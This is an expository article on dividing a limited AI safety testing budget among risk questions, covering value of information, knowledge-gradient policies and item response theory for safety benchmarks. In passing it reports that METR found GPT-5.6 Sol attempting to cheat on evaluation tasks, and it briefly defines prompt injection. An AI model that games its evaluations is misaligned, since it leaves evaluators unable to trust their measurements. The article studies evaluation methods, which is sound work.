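# Dividing a limited testing budget among AI risk questions: sequential and portfolio methods

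## What it means to allocate tests under uncertainty

Test allocation is the problem of using a limited number of observations to make a later decision as good as possible. A hospital that compares staffing plans by simulation faces this problem, and so does a bank deciding whether to pay for a report on a borrower. Research on it goes back to the 1950s and has run in parallel in several fields. Statisticians call it ranking and selection, computer scientists call it multi-armed bandits, and economists call it the value of information.

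A risk question is an uncertain fact about an AI system that bears on a decision, such as whether the system gives novices dangerous help with a weapon. A test is one observation that bears on a risk question and uses part of the budget. It can be as small as a single model run or as large as a whole study with human participants. An evaluator whose budget is too small to test every risk question thoroughly must decide which to test next, how many times, and when to stop and act. The simplest method is uniform allocation, which gives every question the same number of tests and is the usual baseline for judging more sophisticated methods.

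### Who has to choose

AI laboratories must decide how to divide a limited testing budget before they release a model. They also face this choice when they comply with the European Union's AI Act, which has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks since August 2025. Outside auditors and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also run their own evaluations.

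None of them can test everything. One round of nine AI agent benchmarks on nine models cost about $40,000, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that doing every run eight times would cost roughly $320,000. Time is also limited. AISI's *Optimal stopping* observes that evaluations are getting longer while release cycles leave less time to run them. The independent evaluator METR, for example, measures how long a software task an AI agent can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 runs per model, which should take a day but typically take at least one to two weeks because the team has to repair broken tasks and check for cheating. METR skips some models and tends to prioritise evaluations that inform judgements about the risks of autonomous AI. In June 2026 it published its summary for Anthropic's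 Claude Mythos 5 and, 17 days later, its summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside evaluators also tend to test models late. Until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then the company may have been using the model internally for some time, in which case the test is too late to inform the decision to start using it.

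### A release decision, worked through

Suppose a laboratory has a finished model and must either release or withhold it. Before any test, the evaluator puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 0.2 (the prior). Releasing a safe model is worth +10, releasing a dangerous one is worth −60, and withholding is worth 0 either way. Releasing without testing has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so without further evidence the evaluator withholds the model and gets 0.

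Now add a test that flags a dangerous model 80% of the time and clears a safe one 90% of the time. Bayes' theorem turns the prior into a posterior, the probability held after the result. A clear result can come from a safe model (probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or from a dangerous one that the test missed (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which gives

P(dangerous | clear) = 0.04 / (0.72 + 0.04) ≈ 0.05.

After a flag the probability rises to 0.16 / 0.24, or two thirds. Release breaks even when the probability of danger is 1/7, about 0.14, so the evaluator releases after a clear result and withholds after a flag. The expected value of deciding this way is

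0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 60 = 7.2 − 2.4 = 4.8.

The value of information of a test is the expected gain from deciding after seeing the result rather than before, leaving out the cost of the test. Here it is 4.8 − 0 = 4.8. In *Tutorial*, a guide to Bayesian methods for choosing among simulated systems, Frazier (2012) credits the calculation to Howard in 1966. An infallible test would let the evaluator release all the safe models and no others. It would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, the most that any programme of testing for this decision can be worth.

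Two such tests are worth 6.0. The evaluator releases the model only if both come back clear, because one clear result and one flag leave the probability of danger at 0.31, which is too high to release. The probability that the model is safe and passes both tests is 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.648, and the probability that it is dangerous and passes both is 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008. The expected gain from releasing a safe model is then 6.48 and the expected loss from releasing a dangerous one is 0.48, a difference of 6.0. The first test alone is worth 4.8, so the second adds 1.2.

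That figure assumes that the two tests err independently. If they share a blind spot and the second always repeats the first, the pair is worth 4.8 and the second test adds nothing. The figure also assumes that the error rates are known, which is optimistic. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat on the tasks. A test like that has no settled accuracy rate, such as 80% or 90%.

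### When a result is worth nothing

The 4.8 comes entirely from the cases in which the evaluator acts differently because of the test. Change the prior, keep everything else, and the value can vanish:

| Prior probability of danger | Best value without the test | Best value with the test | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 6.5 | 7.95 | 1.45 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
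| 0.40 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator with a prior of 0.01 releases the model even after a flag, because the flag raises the probability only to about 0.07. An evaluator with a prior of 0.50 withholds the model even if the test raises no flag, because the probability falls only to 0.18. In both cases, the result changes the evaluator's estimate without changing the decision. With these payoffs, the test is worth running only for priors between about 0.02 and 0.43.

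The textbook *Optimal Learning* (Powell and Ryzhov, 2018) gives a commercial example with the same structure. A bank can lend $100,000, earning $10,000 if the borrower repays and losing the whole sum otherwise. Since 95% of borrowers repay, lending without further enquiry has an expected value of $4,500. A credit report grades borrowers A, B or C. The bank would lend to an A or a B anyway, so the report changes its decision only for the 18% of borrowers graded C, where refusing the loan avoids an expected loss of about $2,200. The report is therefore worth about $400 per applicant.

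In AI evaluation, the clearest example is a saturated benchmark, which every new model passes. The evaluator knows the result in advance, so the posterior equals the prior. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) ask how much evaluation a regulator may fairly demand under EU law. They say that saturated tests yield limited information, as do tests so hard that progress barely shows. They also describe HonestCyberEval, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities but points the model to the code that contains them. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of risk.

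*Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) applies the same principle to companies that divide tasks among several models. It holds that better measurements of quality matter economically only if they change a deployment valuable enough to justify the measuring. In one of its calculations, the missing information was worth about $35,000.

A test can also fail to change anything because nobody acts on its result. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, Belfer Center, November 2026) reviewed 449 evaluation reports and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Companies may have responded privately, and a finding can also inform governments or users, so those tests were not necessarily worthless.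 But the result makes it hard to assume, as the worked example does, that a flagged model will be withheld.

One objection is that the answer depends on the prior, and reasonable people will hold different ones. Frazier gives the standard reply that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but this reply is weaker when the budget covers only two tests. An evaluator can base the prior on information others can inspect. Mougan and colleagues suggest early indicators such as the model's training data and the scale of its deployment.

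### Choosing tests one at a time

So far the evaluator has run a fixed number of tests, but it is usually better to look at each result before deciding whether to run another. Suppose each test subtracts 0.5 from the value, in the units of the example. Always running two tests gives a net value of 6.0 − 1.0 = 5.0. After a flag, one more test cannot make release the better choice, so an evaluator limited to two tests should run the second only if the first comes back clear. The decisions are just as good, the average number of tests falls from 2 to 1.76, and the net value rises to 5.12.

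A rule of this sort is a policy: it says, for every history of results, which test to run next or whether to stop. Finding the best policy is a dynamic program, a problem solved backwards from its last step. The state of the program is the evaluator's belief, b, meaning the current probabilities on all the risk questions. With at most n tests left, the value of holding belief b is

Vₙ(b) = max { U(b), maxₓ [ −c(x) + E( Vₙ₋₁(b′) | b, x ) ] }, with V₀(b) = U(b).

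U(b) is the value of making the best available decision now. The other term is the expected value of running the best next test x, updating to the belief b′ that its result produces, and continuing optimally from there, minus the test's cost c(x). The expectation weights each possible result by its probability under the current belief.

In principle this recursion solves the problem, but the number of possible beliefs grows so fast that exact solutions exist only for small or special cases. A decision tree is enough for one risk question and a few pass-or-fail tests. A question tested up to ten times, however, can end in any of 66 combinations of flags and clears, counting the histories that stop early. Ten such questions have 66¹⁰ joint combinations, about 1.6 billion billion, and the recursion needs a value for every one. Results on a continuous scale make the problem harder. In the version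 that Frazier treats, each option has two numbers, a mean and a measure of certainty, and the amount of computation rises exponentially with the count of these numbers.

### Myopic, look-ahead and index policies

Practical methods replace the full recursion with a rule that needs less computation. A myopic, or one-step, policy picks each test as if it were the last. It computes the value of information of every available test, subtracts each test's cost, runs the best one, updates the belief and repeats. Frazier reports that such a policy does very well on average at choosing the best of several options, and that it is optimal when there are only two.

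The myopic policy can also stop too soon. In the earlier example, once the evaluator's model has been flagged, the probability of danger is two thirds. One more test is worth nothing, because even a clear result would leave that probability at 0.31, still too high for release, so the myopic policy stops. Yet two more clear results would lower it to 0.09, low enough for release. The chance of that outcome is worth 1.1, while the expected cost is about 0.72, because the evaluator pays for the second test only if the first comes back clear. A look-ahead policy, which works out the consequences of several tests in a row before choosing the next, would therefore continue. Looking ahead takes more computation, which multiplies with each additional step, and relies more heavily on the assumption that repeated tests err independently.

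Another approach, the index policy, gives each option a number computed from that option alone and tests the option with the highest number. In bandit problems, options that can be tested repeatedly are called arms, after the lever of a slot machine. A web overview also called *Optimal Learning* dates the breakthrough to 1974, when John Gittins showed that such numbers give the optimal policy for one class of bandit problem. A problem with K arms that is too hard to solve as a whole then splits into K small problems. This split depends on the arms being unrelated, but risk questions about a single model are often related.

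### Four goals that call for different tests

The best policy also depends on the evaluator's goal. One goal is to earn reward while testing. Every result matters to a doctor trying a drug on a patient, or a company trying a model on live customers. Powell and Ryzhov illustrate this with a baseball manager who can learn about hitters only by playing them. Player A has 36 hits from 100 attempts, B has 1 from 3 and C has 7 from 22. With two turns at bat, starting with B yields 0.74 expected hits, against 0.72 for starting with A. A hit would raise B's average to 0.50, so B would bat again instead of A. C is not worth trying, because even a hit would leave C's average below A's.

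Often the evaluator only wants to pick one option at the end, such as the safest of several configurations of a model. Poor results during testing then do no harm beyond using up the budget for those tests. The aim is to minimize simple regret, the gap in true value between the best option and the one finally chosen. The evaluator should therefore test the close contenders rather than options that are clearly worse.

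Another goal is to estimate a quantity to a stated precision, whether it turns out high or low. Estimating a failure rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 384 runs if the true rate is 50% and about 73 if it is 5%. Uniform allocation uses more runs than necessary on the easy items, and Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* presents AISI's tool optstop as a way to avoid this. However, a precise estimate does not establish that a system is safe. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026), which also seeks narrow intervals on a fixed budget, warns against treating its efficiency estimates as safety guarantees.

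When a decision depends on a threshold, as a release decision can, precision matters only near that threshold. Suppose a laboratory adds a safeguard on any topic where a model gives harmful answers more than 5% of the time. The model has given harmful answers in 12 of 30 attempts on one topic and in 8 of 200 on another. An evaluator who wants good estimates would run more tests on the first topic, because its estimate is far less precise. An evaluator who has to decide where to add safeguards would test the second topic, because its rate is 4% and the margin of error includes 5%, whereas the first topic needs a safeguard whatever its exact rate is.

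The same difference explains how an evaluation can fail to measure what it was meant to and still be useful. METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, but reports that the tasks were too few and too easy to give one. It still judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For that judgment, METR relied on the trend from earlier models and some further information from Anthropic, which together formed a prior that the 38 tasks had not overturned.

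## Choosing the next experiment in a drug search: the knowledge gradient

Chemists looking for a drug often start from a molecule that has some effect on a disease and search for a variant that works better. They make variants by attaching different groups of atoms, called substituents, at fixed sites on the molecule. Five sites with ten possible substituents each give 100,000 variants, and a laboratory has the time and money to make and test only a small fraction of them. Only the best molecule goes forward, so the goal is low simple regret.

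The knowledge gradient is the standard myopic policy for this problem. It computes how much one more test of each option would raise the expected value of the best choice, then tests the option with the largest gain. Gupta and Miescke introduced the method in 1996. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook, 2016) notes that it seems to have attracted little study until Frazier, Powell and Dayanik developed its theory in 2008. In 2009 the same three extended it to options that resemble one another, such as variants of a molecule. The 2009 paper later won a Test of Time award, and *The Knowledge Gradient*, a web guide to the method, includes the award citation.

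### Unrelated options

Suppose the evaluator's belief about option x is a normal distribution with mean μₓ (the current estimate) and standard deviation σₓ, and that a test returns the true value plus noise with variance λ. A test will move the estimate up or down. The evaluator cannot know the direction in advance but can work out the typical size of the move. The change is normal with mean zero and standard deviation

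σ̃ₓ = σₓ² / √(σₓ² + λ).

The move matters only if it changes which option looks best. Let Δₓ be the gap between the estimate for x and the best estimate among the other options. If x is behind, the test pays off only when the estimate rises by more than Δₓ, and the gain is the excess. If x is in the lead, the test pays off only when the estimate falls by more than Δₓ, because the evaluator then switches to the runner-up and avoids a worse choice. The normal distribution is symmetric, so both cases have the same average gain:

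KGₓ = σ̃ₓ · f(−Δₓ/σ̃ₓ), where f(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z).

Here φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. Powell and Ryzhov's textbook works through five options with a noise variance of 1:

| Option | Estimate | Standard deviation | σ̃ | Gap to best other option | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 3.88 | 8 | 0.028 |
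| 2 | 22 | 3 | 2.85 | 6 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 24 | 5 | 4.90 | 4 | 0.573 |
| 4 | 26 | 3 | 2.85 | 2 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 28 | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 0.749 |

Option 3 scores higher than option 4 although its estimate is lower. It is less likely to overtake the leader after one test (21% against 24%), but because its value is more uncertain, its average margin when it does overtake is larger (2.8 against 1.7).

The policy tests option 5, the current leader. If the result is 29, the estimate for option 5 rises to 28.9 and its standard deviation drops from 4 to just under 1. Another test of option 5 is then worth almost nothing. The scores of the options behind it also fall, because their estimates would now have to rise further to overtake it, but option 3 still scores 0.40, and the policy tests it next.

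### Related options

In a drug search, a test of one molecule is also evidence about every molecule that shares a substituent with it. To use that evidence, the evaluator keeps a covariance matrix Σ alongside the estimates. Its entry Σᵢₓ measures how closely the uncertainty about option i tracks the uncertainty about option x. After a test of x with result y, every estimate and every covariance changes:

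μᵢ′ = μᵢ + Σᵢₓ (y − μₓ) / (λ + Σₓₓ)

Σᵢⱼ′ = Σᵢⱼ − Σᵢₓ Σₓⱼ / (λ + Σₓₓ).

Suppose two risk questions each have a prior variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them and a test noise of 1. One test of the first question cuts its variance to 1 − 1/2 = 0.50 and the variance of the untested second question to 1 − 0.64/2 = 0.68. If the result is one unit higher than expected, the first estimate rises by 0.5 and the second by 0.4.

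The knowledge gradient now has to allow for all the estimates moving at once. They all depend on the same test result, so a single standard normal variable Z describes the whole movement. After a test of x, the estimate for option i will be

μᵢ + sᵢZ, where sᵢ = Σᵢₓ / √(λ + Σₓₓ).

Each option's estimated value after the test is thus a straight line in Z. The value of the best choice after the test is the height of the highest line at the observed Z, and the knowledge gradient is the average of that height over Z, minus the best current estimate.

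The algorithm in the 2009 paper computes this average exactly by sorting the lines by slope, discarding those that are never highest, and adding up a contribution from each remaining crossing. A crossing at a point c contributes the difference in slopes times f(−|c|). Suppose option A has an estimate of 5 and a slope of 0, because the test has no bearing on it. Option B, the one under test, has an estimate of 4 and a slope of 2, and its relative C has an estimate of 4 and a slope of 1. C is above A only when Z is greater than 1, but B is above C whenever Z is positive, so C is never highest and is discarded. A and B cross at Z = 0.5, which contributes 2 × f(−0.5) ≈ 0.40.

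Correlation can raise or lower the value of a test, depending on the decision. Suppose the two risk questions above concern the net benefit of letting a model answer questions on two topics, and both estimates are zero. If the laboratory decides on each topic separately, one test of the first topic informs both decisions and is worth 0.51, compared with 0.28 if the topics were unrelated. If the laboratory must allow exactly one topic, the same test is worth only 0.06, because a good result raises both estimates by nearly the same amount and so does little to show which topic is better.

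### 87,120 molecules

Negoescu, Frazier and Powell applied the correlated version to drugs in *The Knowledge-Gradient Algorithm for Sequencing Experiments in Drug Discovery* (2011). The 2009 method could handle only a few thousand options, because it needs a covariance for every pair of options. They demonstrated their method on 87,120 molecules, for which the full covariance matrix would have about 7.6 billion entries.

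They avoided that matrix by using the Free–Wilson model from medicinal chemistry, which assumes that a molecule's value is the value of the bare molecule plus a separate contribution from each substituent. The 100,000 variants in the opening example then depend on only 51 unknown numbers: one for the bare molecule and one for each of the ten substituents at each of the five sites. The computer stores beliefs about those 51 numbers and derives the covariance of any two variants when needed. Two variants are more closely related the more substituents they share, and all variants share the bare molecule.

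Negoescu and colleagues report that using correlations sharply reduces the number of molecules a laboratory has to test, and in their simulated searches the method did better than choosing molecules at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, because a chemist would not search that way. The study is stronger evidence that the calculation is feasible for tens of thousands of options than of how many tests a working laboratory would save. The savings also depend on the additive model. If two substituents work well separately but badly together, the model will overestimate every molecule that has both until the laboratory tests one of them.

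### Guarantees and known weaknesses

The knowledge gradient is optimal by construction when only one test is left, and for any number of tests when there are only two unrelated options. With unlimited testing and normally distributed results, it eventually finds the best option, which is why Frazier, Powell and Dayanik called it "asymptotically optimal". Yang, Gao and Ho (2023), in *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm*, point out that this is a weak property, because uniform allocation has it too.

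For budgets in between, Frazier, Powell and Dayanik proved a limit on the policy's loss. One test can add at most about 0.4 times the largest σ̃, so the policy loses at most that much for each test after the first. The limit is useful for two or three tests but soon becomes too loose. For ten tests of the five textbook options, it is 17.6, more than twice the difference between the highest and lowest estimates. *On the Finite-Time Performance of the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (2022) adds upper and lower bounds on simple regret and on the probability of a wrong choice, also for unrelated options with normally distributed results.

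Yang and colleagues proved that, as tests accumulate, the knowledge gradient does not reduce the probability of choosing wrongly at the fastest possible rate, because it gives too few tests to the best option and too many to the rest. Their formulas imply that with five equally noisy options, four of them tied for second place, the knowledge gradient needs about 11% more tests than the best possible rule to reach the same very low error rate. If one rival is close and the other three are three times as far behind, it needs about 38% more. Their revised rule keeps the one-step calculation but scores each test by how much it raises the probability of picking the best option, and it reaches the optimal rate. An evaluator who would lose little by picking a close second has less reason to switch, because the original score already includes the size of a mistake.

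A different problem arises when single tests are very noisy, because the value of repeated tests can then follow an S-shaped curve, close to zero at first and steep later. A variant called KG(\*) therefore scores batches of tests.

The policy's most serious weakness appears when every result counts, as when a doctor treats patients. The online version of the policy scores each option by its expected immediate reward plus the one-step value of learning multiplied by the weight of all future rewards. Edwards and colleagues proved that this score can favour one option over another that has a higher expected reward and more left to learn about it.

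Under their formulas, the policy can choose a treatment that is worse for both the patient and learning. Suppose a doctor's beliefs about two treatments are equivalent to one success in 10 patients for the first and one in 11 for the second. The first is the better choice for the patient because its success rate is higher, and the better choice for learning because its record is shorter. One failure would lower its rate to one in 11, equal to the second's. No single result can put it behind, so the policy assigns no value to learning about it. One success would put the second treatment ahead, so the policy does assign value to learning about that one. If there is no end date and each patient counts for more than 0.6 times as much as the one before, the policy chooses the second treatment.

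Edwards and colleagues found that such errors are more common when success rates are low. They do not occur with normally distributed results, although the policy can still undervalue learning about the leading option. When options were correlated, the online knowledge gradient did not seem to outperform other policies by enough to justify the extra computation. The case for the correlated version is stronger in a drug search, where only the final choice matters.

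### Choosing items from a safety benchmark

Evaluators of language models face a similar choice when a benchmark has thousands of items and they can afford only some of them. The usual tool here is item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing. It gives each model a single number θ for its ability, which on a safety benchmark means its tendency to respond safely. Each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. The probability of a safe response is

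P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

An item's Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), measures how much the response will narrow the estimate of θ. An item with a discrimination (a) of 2 provides 1.0 if the probability of a safe response (P) is 50%, but only 0.19 if it is 95%. The adaptive procedure picks the item with the most information at the current estimate of θ, records the response, updates the estimate and repeats. Like the knowledge gradient, it plans only one test ahead. But it maximises the precision of an estimate rather than the value of a decision, so it will continue to refine the estimate of θ after the decision is clear.

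Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tried the procedure on six safety benchmarks. Their experiment was a replay, which runs an allocation rule on results that researchers have already collected in full, so that they can check its choices. They repeatedly set aside ten models at random, fitted the item parameters to the others, and compared the ranking of the ten on a few items with their ranking on the whole benchmark. The measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The table gives the number of items at which the adaptive procedure first reached 0.90, or for SafetyBench the number at which the search ended:

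| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The adaptive procedure saved at least 80% of the items on the five benchmarks where it reached 0.90. In the AISI study *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted item response models to data from eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Their post of the same name reports that their efficiency results agree with those of Spagliardi and colleagues.

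However, much of the saving comes from redundancy in the benchmarks rather than from adaptive selection. On AIR-Bench, 38 items chosen at random reached an agreement of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for 38 chosen adaptively. Random selection would therefore have avoided more than 99% of the testing without fitting any model. On HarmBench, random selection did as well as the adaptive procedure, and on SafetyBench it did much better once the number of items was large.

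On SafetyBench, Spagliardi and colleagues also tried a mixed method that chose items at random but still estimated θ with the fitted model. It reached 0.97 as well, so the problem was the adaptive procedure's choice of items. A fixed selection that also used the fitted parameters, but had to draw equally from four difficulty levels, reached 0.91. This suggests that the most discriminating items on SafetyBench were too narrow a sample of what the whole benchmark measures.

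A release decision also needs more than a correct ranking. AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, and six items can test at most six of them. Six items may be enough to rank a model against its competitors, but they cannot show whether its rate of harmful answers on a particular topic is above a threshold.

### When the correlations are wrong

The correlations in the drug search come from a theory about molecules, whereas those in item response theory come from the answers of earlier models. If models that failed one item usually failed another, a new model's failure on the first lowers its expected result on the second. The fitted parameters summarise those earlier answers, and Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the parameters are specific to the models tested, not fixed properties of the items.

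There may be few past results to draw on. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, caution that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing, for which the standard methods were designed. For SafetyBench, Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 models and set ten aside, so they had to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from 19 answers.

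The form of the statistical model can also be wrong. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on capability benchmarks and needed only 41 of about 5,600 items on one of them. They also found that 3–6% of the items in five major benchmarks had negative discrimination, meaning that better AI models were more likely to get them wrong. Spagliardi and colleagues' version allows only positive discrimination, so it cannot represent such items. It also assumes that safety is one trait, but as they acknowledge, an AI model may refuse direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

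The replay does not really test the hardest case, a new model trained in a new way, because the ten models set aside were chosen at random from the same pool as the models used for fitting. If a laboratory has just trained its model to refuse direct requests, the model's results on direct requests may no longer predict its results on prompt injection. The adaptive procedure would still infer its prompt injection results from its direct request results.

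In the earlier example with two risk questions, the evaluator assumes a correlation of 0.8, tests only the first question and reports a variance of 0.68 for the second. If the true correlation for the new model is 0.4, the expected squared error on the second question is 1.00, the same as before the test. If the true correlation is zero, the error rises to 1.32, and the evaluator would have done better not to update the second estimate. The reported variance is 0.68 in every case because its formula uses the assumed correlation, not the test result. Only tests of the second question can reveal the mistake, and the policy is less likely to choose them because it treats part of the uncertainty about that question as already resolved. An evaluator can guard against this by reserving some of the budget for items chosen at random from every topic and scoring them with a plain average that doesn't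 use the fitted correlations.

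## When a single test is worth nothing: weak tests and uncalibrated proxies

A myopic policy goes wrong when a test is too weak to change the decision on its own, or is useful only in combination with a different test. The test's one-step value is then zero or nearly zero, so the policy never runs the test, even if a series of tests would be worth much more than it costs.

### A test that is right 60% of the time

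Take the release decision from the opening section, with its prior of 0.2 and its payoffs of +10 for releasing a safe model, −60 for releasing a dangerous one and 0 for withholding. Suppose the only test available gives the right answer 60% of the time, whether the model is safe or dangerous. A clear result comes from a safe model with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and from a dangerous one with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so

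P(dangerous | clear) = 0.08 / 0.56 = 1/7.

That is exactly the probability at which release breaks even. After a clear result, the expected gain and expected loss from releasing are both 4.8. Releasing after a flag is worse, so neither result makes releasing better than not releasing, and the test is worth 0.

Two clear results lower the probability of danger to 0.10, which is low enough for release. The expected gain is then 2.88 and the expected loss 1.92, so two tests are worth 0.96. Longer series are worth more:

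| Number of tests | Value of information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 1.65 |
| 6 | 2.20 |
| 24 | 4.92 |

The third and fifth tests add nothing because the evaluator gains from release only when clear results outnumber flags by at least two. After an odd number of tests, the smallest possible lead is one, and release at that lead only breaks even.

A myopic evaluator, who considers one test at a time, values this test at 0 and never runs it if it costs anything. An evaluator who considers tests in pairs would pay up to 0.48 for each, or about 0.62 if the second test is skipped whenever the first raises a flag. Even so, it takes 24 runs of the weak test to match the 4.8 that one run of the earlier test was worth, so the weak test is the better buy only if each run costs less than about a twenty-fourth as much.

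Weak tests also make uniform allocation risky. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of ten tests for ten models, each with this same release decision. Running one test on each model is worth nothing in total. Running two tests on each of five models is worth 4.8, even if the evaluator picks the five at random, and running all ten on a single model is worth 3.07.

### Why a little information can be worthless

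The same pattern appears if the evaluator improves the test instead of repeating it. For a single test that is right with probability q, the value in this example is

V(q) = max(0, 20q − 12), for q between 0.5 and 1.

Raising the accuracy from 50% (a coin toss) to 60% is worth nothing, and raising it from 60% to 70% is worth 2. Economists call such a value nonconcave, meaning that returns to information increase over some range.

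Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that this follows from two general conditions. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates and extends their theorem, which concerns a decision-maker who can buy more or less information, starting from none. First, the probabilities of the possible results must change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. Second, the best action must also change continuously, starting from a single action that the decision-maker would take whatever the result. The marginal value of the first bit of information is then zero. With very little information, the decision-maker does almost the same thing after every result, and a result has value only if it changes the action. Unless the information is useless in any quantity, its marginal value must therefore rise at some point.

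Chade and Schlee show with examples that the conclusion can fail when its conditions do not hold. One exception occurs when the decision-maker is indifferent between two actions. If the prior in the release example were 1/7 instead of 0.2, the evaluator would be indifferent between releasing and withholding, and one 60% test would be worth 1.7.

Another exception is a result that is rare but conclusive. Suppose a test exposes a dangerous model with probability θ and never flags a safe one. An evaluator with a prior of 0.05 that the model is dangerous would release it by default. Each exposure then prevents a loss of 60, so the test is worth 0.05 × 60 × θ = 3θ, which is positive even when θ is 1%. An evaluator with a prior of 0.2 would withhold the model by default, so the test helps only if passing it is reassuring enough to justify release. That requires a test that catches more than a third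 of dangerous models.

Chade and Schlee conclude that the sufficient conditions are strong, but that increasing returns are difficult to rule out in any fairly general model. In one of their examples, which has a simple quadratic payoff, each additional observation is worth more than the last at every sample size.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that the answer depends on how one measures the amount of information. He measures it by how far the result is expected to move the decision-maker's beliefs, for instance by the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. He also lets the decision-maker choose the most useful experiment that provides a given amount of information. Each additional unit of information is then worth no more than the one before, and even the first small amount has positive value.

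The reason is that a small chance of a strong test can replace a weak test. By the entropy measure, the 60% test provides 2.6% as much information as an infallible one. A 2.6% chance of running the infallible test provides the same amount and is worth 0.026 × 8, or about 0.2, whereas the 60% test is worth 0. If an adversary chooses the experiment instead, Whitmeyer finds that small amounts of information are worthless at almost every prior.

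His result supports concentrating a budget. An evaluator with many similar decisions can run a strong test on a few of them instead of a weak test on all. The result doesn't help an evaluator who has only weak tests, because they can't buy 2.6% of an infallible test.

### The S-curve and the KG(\*) rule

The knowledge gradient runs into the same trouble when it compares noisy options. A block of n tests of one option acts like a single test with the noise variance λ divided by n, so the typical size of the move in the estimate becomes

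σ̃(n) = σ² / √(σ² + λ/n),

and the knowledge gradient formula then gives the value of the whole block. Suppose an option trails the leader by 1, with a prior standard deviation of 1 and a noise variance of 16:

| Tests in the block | Value of the block | Average per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 0.0020 | 0.0005 |
| 8 | 0.0098 | 0.0012 |
| 17 | 0.0267 | 0.0016 |
| 32 | 0.0435 | 0.0014 |
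| 64 | 0.0592 | 0.0009 |

The value of the block follows an S-curve as the number of tests grows. It is nearly flat at first, then rises steeply, then levels off as it approaches its ceiling of 0.083. The curve starts nearly flat because a single result is so noisy that only an extreme one would put this option in the lead. Reyes and Powell (2020), in *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation*, warn that an S-curve is almost guaranteed when a test can only succeed or fail, which is how many AI evaluations score each run.

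Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, proved that the value of information is "eventually concave", meaning that returns diminish once every option has had enough tests. They also showed that, paradoxically, when many options look identical, it is often better to ignore some of them completely than to divide the tests equally.

Powell and Ryzhov reproduce a calculation for a budget of 50 tests and up to 50 options. If the noise variance is half the prior variance, the evaluator does best by testing all 50 options once. If the noise variance is 16 times the prior variance, the best plan is to test only eight options, picked arbitrarily, about six times each. The option finally chosen is then expected to be 0.75 prior standard deviations better than average, compared with 0.55 if the evaluator tests all 50 once.

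This advice suits a search for one good option, such as the best of 50 system prompts, because an untested prompt does no harm if nobody uses it. It does not apply directly to risk questions about a single model. If the evaluator ignores 42 of 50 possible hazards, the released model may still have them.

Frazier and Powell's remedy is the KG(\*) rule. For each option, the evaluator finds the block length with the highest average value per test, then tests the option whose best average is highest. In the table that length is 17, and the average is more than a thousand times the value of a single test. Reyes and Powell explain that the evaluator runs one test, updates the beliefs and recalculates, so there is no need to commit to the whole block. *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection* (2010) describes the "blinkered" scheme, which also values a sequence of identical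 measurements before choosing the next one. In the release example, the best block is a pair of tests, with an average value of 0.48 per test.

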